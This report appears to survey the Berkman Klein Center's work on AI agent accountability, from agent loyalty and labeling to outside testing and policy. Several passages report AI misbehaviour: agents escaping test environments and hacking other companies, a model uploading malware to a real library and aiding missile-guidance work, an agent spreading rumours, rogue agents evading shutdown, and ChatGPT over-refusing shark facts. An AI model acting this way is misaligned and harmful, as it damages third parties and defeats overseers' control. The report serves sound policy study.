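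Other researchers have approached the problem from law and economics. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) calls it the "agentic loyalty problem", in which an agent puts the interests of the company that deploys it ahead of the user's goals. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) warns that developers may steer agents this way and finds no requirement to disclose it and no standard way of doing so. The Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative's *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026) offers a framework for evaluating agents in light of the fiduciary duties that the law imposes on people who act for others. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar argue that people should control agents of their own, which would require public access to computing power and to capable models that the big platforms don't own.

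Zittrain proposes that AI agents have a legal duty to their users. A human agent who picks stocks for a client's retirement may not choose them for the commission, and Zittrain thinks AI agents need similar rules, especially if they are free to use and have to make money some other way. He has worked on this with the law professor Jack Balkin, who coined the term "information fiduciaries" for companies with such duties toward their users.

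Zittrain's idea of loyalty goes further than obedience. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space*, he imagines agents loyal to "what we want to want", which could step in at moments of weakness, with the user's permission. For example, an agent might block a late-night purchase by someone trying to save money. The agent would have to put the user's earlier preference ahead of a new instruction, which is close to the rigidity that Boddy and Joseph would let regulators reduce. The two ideas are compatible if the user chooses the rule in advance and can cancel it later, though perhaps not during a moment of weakness.

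Loyalty to the user also doesn't protect other people. In one of Zittrain's examples, an agent told to get a student out of a boring lecture calls in a bomb threat. In an interview the center shared as *AI Agents and Trust* (2025), he asked what agents owe "to society at large" as well as to the people they talk to.

### Step limits and license plates

Zittrain first set out his proposals in "We Need to Control AI Agents Now", a July 2024 article in *The Atlantic*. He worries more about ordinary programs that nobody is watching than about one brilliant machine. His favorite example is a used book on Amazon that reached about $2.4 million. One seller's program apparently set its price at 99 percent of a competitor's, while the competitor's program charged about 30 percent more than the first seller. Although neither program was broken, each round raised prices by almost 29 percent, enough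 to take a $20 book past $2 million in fewer than 50 rounds.

One of Zittrain's remedies is to have an agent stop after a certain number of steps until a person restarts it. The idea comes from the internet, where each packet of data carries a "time to live", a limit on how many times routers may pass it along, so that a lost packet doesn't circulate forever. That limit works because routers do the counting. Agents have no agreed unit for a step, and an agent that can start another could get a fresh count, so the limit would need the cooperation of the companies that host them.

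He also wants agents to carry labels, like license plates, that let the authorities trace the people responsible without revealing their names to everyone. To encourage labeling, the law could cap the liability of anyone whose agent carries a label. The cap would appeal to large companies, but victims would bear any loss above it. People who release harmful agents on purpose wouldn't bother with a label, so the pressure on them would have to come from businesses that refuse unlabeled agents, such as a pizza shop that gets an order for a thousand pizzas.

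The center took up these ideas in two workshops in 2026. The first, *Towards an Internet Ecosystem for Sane Autonomous Agents* (2026), was a closed meeting on February 9 about oversight, identification and control over levels of agency, including whether standards for identifying agents could come from industry, regulation or the kind of collaboration that produced the internet's protocols. The second, *Building the Infrastructure of the Agentic Age* (2026), took place at Harvard's Radcliffe campus on March 9 and 10. Participants discussed how closely to tie agents to their creators, how anonymous a license plate should be, and what to do about large teams of agents that could sway markets or elections. The center says they left with "concrete, actionable ideas", but its summary lists only the questions they discussed.

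Others have made similar proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, from April 2026, calls for ways to trace agents across time and systems, because their actions may not correspond neatly to one human operator. In August the Center for AI Safety and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins, held a workshop on the subject. An AI Frontiers article that drew on the workshop recommends IDs, registration, and limits on what agents can do in the financial system, so that a rogue agent can't amass much money.

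### Dogs, wolves and a new species

An identifier for an AI agent, like a license plate, helps only if it leads to someone. Jordi Weinstock, an adviser to the center who teaches law at Harvard, has spent years studying what happens when an autonomous system can't be traced to anyone. He began with self-driving cars and developed the idea further with Zittrain and Joseph. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), he sorts agents like canines, by how dangerous they are and whether anyone controls them.

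| | Someone is responsible | Nobody is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: an Air Canada chatbot offered a discount that the airline didn't want to honor | Fox: an agent spread false rumors about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| More dangerous | Pit bull: a military uses an AI system | Wolf: an agent empties someone's crypto wallet |

The comparison helps most with liability. Someone bitten by a Pomeranian can sue its owner, much as the Air Canada passenger successfully sued the airline, but a wolf has no owner to sue. Considering danger and control separately also shows that different animals need different remedies. A pit bull's owner needs a reason to train it, while foxes and wolves have to be kept out with barriers. Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could block any agent without the equivalent of a collar, or that a shop could let agents browse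 but not buy.

He describes two ways an agent could end up without an owner. Agents may create other agents through thousands of layers until nobody can connect an act to a person, or someone may start an agent and forget about it, which makes it a stray. A person started the process in both cases, so some apparent wolves may have owners whom nobody has found yet. For those, better labels and records would be enough.

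Weinstock raises the possibility of giving true wolves legal personhood, in the limited sense that corporations have it, so that a court could hear a case against the agent itself. Winning would be worth little unless the agent had money, so the law would probably have to require a deposit or insurance. He also hopes that wild agents can be domesticated, as wolves are said to have domesticated themselves by behaving well at the edge of a village in return for food. The equivalent of food for an agent might be computing power and access to payment systems, which companies could refuse to agents that break the rules.

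In late 2024 Joseph worried that AI agents were so unreliable that people would give up on them. In October 2026 he told Farrar (2026), in *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, that he expected a surge of agents, many of them fully autonomous and with nobody accountable for them. He finds it helpful to think of agents as something like a new species, partly because training a leading model is often more like steering an organism's growth than building a machine.

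He also says the comparison fails in two ways. People have moral intuitions about animals that they may not want to apply to software. And an animal usually does harm in a single violent act, while a swarm of fairly harmless agents may do damage that only appears over time and in total. The second difference matters for liability, because a victim would have no single harmful act to point to. It is also a problem for the agency sliders, since every agent could be under its limit.

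Joseph also thinks such agents would be hard to switch off. Someone would have to trace the harm to a rogue agent, find the hardware and whoever is responsible for it, and have the means to force a shutdown. The agent might run in a foreign data center, on hacked computers, or on anonymous servers paid for with cryptocurrency.

*The Internet Was Built for Human Agency*, published by Tech Policy Press in September 2026, rejects the premise. It argues that the main risk is people giving capable systems too many permissions, and that people and organizations remain responsible for the goals they set and the systems they deploy. This better describes the best-known incidents so far, in which agents at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. Those agents had identifiable owners with money and lawyers, and treating the agents as a new species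 could give those owners an excuse to avoid responsibility. The label is best kept for agents with no person or organization behind them.

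## Accountability: outside testing, platforms, child safety and public policy

An AI company is accountable when people outside it can find out what its system does and make the company answer for it. Finding out requires tests, data and people with the skill to use them, and holding the company to account requires a court, a regulator or customers who can leave. Most of the center's own work so far has been on finding out what AI systems do.

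### Lessons from social media

The Berkman Klein Center began by drawing on its knowledge of platforms. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, it held three short online conversations about technical oversight. The center's *Responsible Generative AI* page explains that it held them because many proposed laws relied on audits and access to company data, but nobody had settled what auditors outside the industry would need.

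Rumman Chowdhury, then the Berkman Klein Center's Responsible AI Fellow, had run a Twitter team that looked for harm in the company's own algorithms. She opened the series in a conversation with Reva Schwartz of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had led work on a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. They were to discuss whether generative AI had created new harms or only changed familiar ones, such as bias and lost jobs, according to the center's announcement, *How is Generative AI changing the landscape of AI harms?* In the second conversation, Bruce Schneier discussed how to balance transparency and security, since details that help honest researchers can also help attackers.

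The third guests were Julia Angwin and Brandon Silverman. In its *Enabling Accountable Technical Oversight of Generative AI* announcement, the Berkman Klein Center complained that the debate often focused solely on passing laws, and asked what journalists and civil society could do. Silverman had co-founded CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which posts were spreading on social media. Facebook, now Meta, bought it in 2016 and shut it down in August 2024, after reporters and researchers had come to depend on it. AI researchers could likewise lose access that depends on a developer's goodwill.

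Chowdhury also helped write a fuller argument that year, *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023). It argues that developers should not make the big decisions about their models alone, and that outsiders should test and audit the models. It sets six conditions for doing this well: access, a searching attitude, proportion to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. Independence is hard to combine with access and funding, because the company under examination is often the easiest source of both.

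Chatbots are harder for outsiders to monitor than social media platforms. People post on Facebook or X for others to read, so an outsider with the right tool can measure how far a false story spreads. Conversations with a chatbot are private, and the same question may get a different answer the next day. Outsiders have to run their own tests or ask the company for records, which contain users' private information.

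Responsibility may be easier to assign for a chatbot's answers than for users' posts on a platform. US law largely shields platforms from liability for those posts, but a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own system, so that protection is poorly suited to it. In October 2025, the Berkman Klein Center held a public event on the psychology and liability of chatbots, according to its list of AI events.

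### Moderating with AI and moderating models

Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's first content rules and later ran trust and safety at OpenAI, gave a talk at the center in March 2024 on why moderation fails. In the version published by Iyer (2024) in *Transcript*, Willner thinks the platforms' values are a smaller problem than people's poor ability to sort things into categories, whatever values the categories express. He said people usually blame the platforms' values because they assume the companies are greedy or indifferent.

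His best evidence comes from an exercise at Facebook with twelve full-time employees who had spent a year reporting images of child sexual abuse to the authorities. Asked to classify material without talking to each other, they agreed only about 40 percent of the time, even though almost nobody disputes the values involved. Another team, in India, was told to remove anything "sexually explicit" and began deleting photos of people kissing and holding hands. Moderators can't keep a hundred-page policy in mind for a thousand decisions a day, so they work from a rough memory of it. Older software doesn't help much, because it learns to predict what those same moderators would have decided.

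A language model can instead read the policy each time and apply it to the post. Willner said that within a week or two of getting GPT-4, he and a couple of engineers got it to match his own decisions more than 90 percent of the time. If the company changes a sentence in the policy, the model's decisions change at once, so the company can test a rule before imposing it.

That figure measures agreement with one expert. It suggests that a model can apply a company's rules consistently, but doesn't show whether the rules are good. Willner accepted this, and predicted more fighting over values once companies can enforce them.

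Consistent enforcement would help outsiders, who could run the same policy and model on their own examples and see what gets removed. The model's explanations are less reliable evidence. Willner called them "reason-shaped" and found them useful for fixing a policy, whether or not the model really reasons. Someone who has lost an account needs the real reason, but a model can give a plausible one that had little to do with its decision. Changing one detail of a post and running it again is a better way to find that reason.

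Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?*, a response to the talk, points out that experienced human moderators outperformed GPT-4 in OpenAI's own 2023 comparison. Models have improved greatly since then. Its other objection, that a cheap and accurate moderation system could also be used for censorship, holds up better. Willner raised the same danger. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Automating Content Policy* page, he returned to the center in October 2025 as co-founder of Zentropi, a company that developed a small model for classifying content. He therefore now has a commercial interest in AI moderation.

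Willner also argued that AI developers have inherited the platforms' problem, because they train models on examples of good and bad answers that someone has to sort. OpenAI had a reasonable aim in teaching an early ChatGPT to avoid violence, but the examples were poorly sorted, so it refused to give facts about sharks.

Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale, who spoke at the center two weeks before Willner, study sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai, where people share whole models. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) explain that a model is both a piece of content and a tool, and that the harm it does depends on what people ask of it. This makes a model harder to judge than a post, which a moderator can simply read. One of their cases is GPT-4chan, which Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, trained in 2022 on posts from 4chan's notoriously offensive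 politics board and uploaded to Hugging Face. Researchers might want such a model to study hate speech, but trolls might use it to produce more. Hugging Face eventually blocked downloads.

In announcing their Berkman Klein Center talk, *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, the speakers asked whether these sites could become a "careful, fair, and proportionate" place to regulate. A marketplace can require documentation or make users apply for access to a risky model, whereas a regulator can't do either with a file on someone's laptop. But a marketplace can't control copies of an open model that people have already made, so these checks work best before a model becomes popular.

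### Disinformation

In the Berkman Klein Center's 2024–25 update, Chowdhury warned that people had drawn the wrong lesson from the 2024 US election. Disinformation had seemed less harmful than many feared, but she expected it to become much harder to detect and predicted that the next presidential election would "look very different". Platforms identify fake accounts partly by their short histories, computer-generated faces and suspicious followers. AI could give thousands of accounts long histories and natural conversations with each other.

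Tom Graham, who runs a synthetic media company, described a less deliberate problem in the same feature. He had watched a TikTok video about a real 1970s project in which Florida dumped tires in the ocean to create a fish habitat. About a minute in, the video introduced a young Australian billionaire who was supposedly paying for the cleanup. She didn't exist, and AI software had taken her name and photo from a beautician in Brisbane. Graham guessed that AI had a part in 30 to 40 percent of TikTok content.

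Both warnings are based on experience rather than measurement. Chowdhury's prediction will be hard to check because undetected campaigns can't be counted. Her test case, the 2028 election, hasn't happened yet.

### Testing AI for young people

In July 2026 the center launched its AI and Youth Safety Research Initiative, which supports teams led by Harvard faculty. The teams will study how AI affects young people's learning, development, decisions and well-being. *Announcing New Research Initiative Focused on AI and Youth Safety* lists benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests for comparing systems, as a main focus. The center also plans to bring researchers together with companies and officials, and to turn the evidence into practical advice. It had no results to report at the launch.

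The initiative works with the Youth AI Safety Institute, which the nonprofit Common Sense Media started in May 2026 to test AI products and rate them for parents. In *Making AI safety evaluations smarter*, Robbie Torney acknowledges that there is much the testers don't know. Most tests send questions straight to the underlying model because that is cheap, so they miss the age checks, parental controls and crisis warnings in the product a teenager uses. A researcher or another AI system plays the teenager, and nobody knows how realistic this is. When a second model grades the answers, it may have the same blind spots as the first.

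The institute's current method is slower. Its staff set up accounts for a child of a particular age, hold the conversations themselves and review the answers with child-safety experts. A full assessment can take weeks, and by then the company may have changed the product. Under the collaboration, the institute will decide what needs measuring and the center will help work out which methods measure it properly.

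The center could contribute most by checking whether products with good scores harm fewer young people. This would require following real teenagers over time and comparing their experience with the scores of the products they use. Such a study would be slow and raise privacy problems, but without one a benchmark mostly reflects its designers' opinions.

Common Sense Media pays for the initiative through a fund it created at the center. *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the institute has a budget of $20 million a year and that its backers include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* page acknowledges that makers of products the institute evaluates help pay for it, but says the institute alone is responsible for its standards, research and evaluations and has full editorial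 control over what it publishes. Bruce Reed, who leads the institute, told Hendrix that the companies have no say in the tests or the results, and that companies "yell" at Common Sense all the time over its ratings.

The early ratings don't settle whether funders influence Common Sense's judgments. It rated ChatGPT-5 "high" risk even though OpenAI's foundation is a funder, which is some evidence of independence. It rated Anthropic's Claude only "moderate" and Grok "unacceptable". Those ratings may be fair, but a parent can't tell from the labels alone.

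Funders could also influence the work without changing any ratings. A group that needs its funding renewed may prefer to study harms that companies can fix, such as a missing crisis warning, rather than whether children should use companion chatbots at all. The center is one step further from the companies, and it did not say in its announcement whether any company money goes into its fund. The center could address much of the concern by publishing the funding agreement and enough detail about each test for an unfunded researcher to repeat it.

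### Reviewing Anthropic's constitution

Jonathan Zittrain and Jordi Weinstock, both of the center, were among more than a dozen outside reviewers of the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, along with a California judge and a Vatican official. Anthropic published the 84-page document in January 2026. Larkin reports that Anthropic consulted them, so their role was advisory.

Zittrain moderated a panel about AI constitutions at the center on September 17, 2026. The speakers included Weinstock and Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's internal think tank. Zittrain pointed out that Anthropic doesn't regard Claude's constitution as a constitution in the law school sense. A country's constitution sets up courts and other bodies that can restrain the government, whereas Anthropic writes Claude's constitution, trains the model on it, judges the results and can rewrite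 it.

Kingsland conceded that Claude won't always follow the rules in its constitution. In one case, the model Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was working in a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library. Someone removed the malware within an hour, but the upload arguably broke one of the constitution's "hard constraints", the rules that leave the least room for judgment. In another case, Claude helped Yemeni soldiers design missile-guidance software before Anthropic banned their accounts. Kingsland suggested a competition to find more cases of Claude breaking its constitution.

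Advice of this kind can improve a document, and critics can judge a company against the rules it publishes. But being consulted on a text doesn't in itself let a reviewer test the model or penalize the company, so the advice does not hold the company to account. The public knows about the malware in part because Anthropic chose to report it. A list of distinguished reviewers might even reassure people more than it should. The proposed competition would do more for accountability if outsiders ran it and published every result.

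Frazier (2026) argues in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating what these documents contain would face a First Amendment obstacle in the United States. A law requiring companies to report how often their models break the companies' published rules would leave the choice of values to the companies. They might challenge it as compelled speech, but it would be easier to defend than a law that dictated the values.

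### When to make rules

Alex Pascal, who worked on social media and AI policy in the Biden administration before he became the center's executive director, thinks governments should mostly treat AI like other products. He told Farrar (2026) in *Harvard Expert* that officials should decide what the technology is for, then set incentives and hold companies responsible for harm. He thinks policy pays too much attention to the most advanced models and too little to AI in health care, hiring, education and relationships. He praises the states for experimenting. He makes a partial exception for autonomous agents, which have worried him more since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

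Pascal also wants governments to act before they are certain. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that it always seems too early to regulate a new technology until it is too late. He thinks governments made a mistake by waiting to regulate social media. In his view, officials don't need a deep technical understanding of AI, because they understand people and what matters to them.

Congress could demand safer cars without knowing how to design one, but it needed an agency with engineers who could run crash tests. The comparison between chatbots and products such as cars is weakest on testing, because a car model stays much the same for a year while a chatbot may change in a week. Pascal's approach therefore depends on the kind of testing that the youth initiative is still trying to develop.

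Zittrain has a different answer to the same dilemma. In the Berkman Klein Center's 2024–25 update, he discusses "dynamic regulation", which Lucas Schmuck, a student researcher at the center, had been studying. Under this approach, a legislature passes a rule now that takes effect only if a stated event happens. For example, a law could require outside testing of companion chatbots once one in ten teenagers uses them every day. Many laws already depend on a present fact, such as a company's size, and dynamic regulation would extend the idea to future facts. Zittrain thinks such rules might meet less opposition because they impose no burden on anyone at first. He concedes that the approach can feel like a lot of work for a future that may never come.

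The trigger is the difficult part of a conditional rule. Usage is fairly easy to count, but a rule that takes effect when a model can "deceive its users" would bring years of argument over whether the model had reached that point. If only the company can measure this, it also decides when the law takes effect, so a conditional rule would need a disclosure duty that applies from the start. Zittrain has supported something close to that. He thinks regulation could lightly require developers to keep an inventory of what they are doing, and Harvard Magazine's *Proactive AI Policy* (2024) reports that he floated policies to encourage data collection and disclosure.

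He also believes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made a difference in the short time it was in force. It established that the public should know some details of how companies train the most advanced models, and it directed agencies such as NIST to build expertise. Donald Trump revoked it, as he had promised, on his first day back in office in January 2025. Agencies can keep their expertise after an order is revoked, but a disclosure requirement usually needs a statute to last.

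### Policy work and its influence

The center often brings policymakers and researchers together. In May 2024 it took part in a call on AI regulation around the world with the Network of Centers, an international group of internet research institutes. In June 2025 the center and the IAPP, a membership organization for privacy professionals, held Navigate, a two-day retreat for leaders from government, industry, universities and civil society. A February 2026 event was about whether Congress can stop states from regulating AI. The center says it also took its work to the Massachusetts State House in 2025, but does not name a bill or a legislator.

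Some members have had more direct roles as individuals. Chowdhury served as a US science envoy for AI and on a Department of Homeland Security board on AI safety. Schneier testified to a House committee in June 2025 about the security risks in how the Department of Government Efficiency handled federal data. Lawrence Lessig supported California's vetoed AI safety bill.

Schneier also writes about AI and democracy with Nathan Sanders, a data scientist affiliated with the center. In a January 2023 essay in *The New York Times*, they warned that AI could do the work of lobbyists by finding the legislators with the most influence over a bill and writing messages to sway them. Their more hopeful 2025 book, *Rewiring Democracy*, argues that AI increases the power of whoever uses it, so it can help citizens and public agencies as well as lobbyists. They favor "public AI", models accountable to the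 public instead of shareholders. Sanders has pursued the book's hopes on a small scale in Massachusetts, where he helped start MAPLE, a website that makes it easier for residents to read bills and submit testimony.

These examples show that people at the center have access to policymakers, but there is little evidence that they changed a policy. In its accounts of the retreat and the State House work, the center does not identify a law, agency rule or company practice that changed as a result. Lessig's bill failed, and there is no sign here that testimony persuaded a committee. The constitution review comes closest to documented influence because Anthropic asked for the advice, but that doesn't show that Zittrain or Weinstock changed a passage. Some influence may have gone unrecorded, since officials rarely credit a seminar for an idea. The center could make its influence easier to trace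 by publishing its recommendations to governments and companies, and later reporting which ones they adopted.
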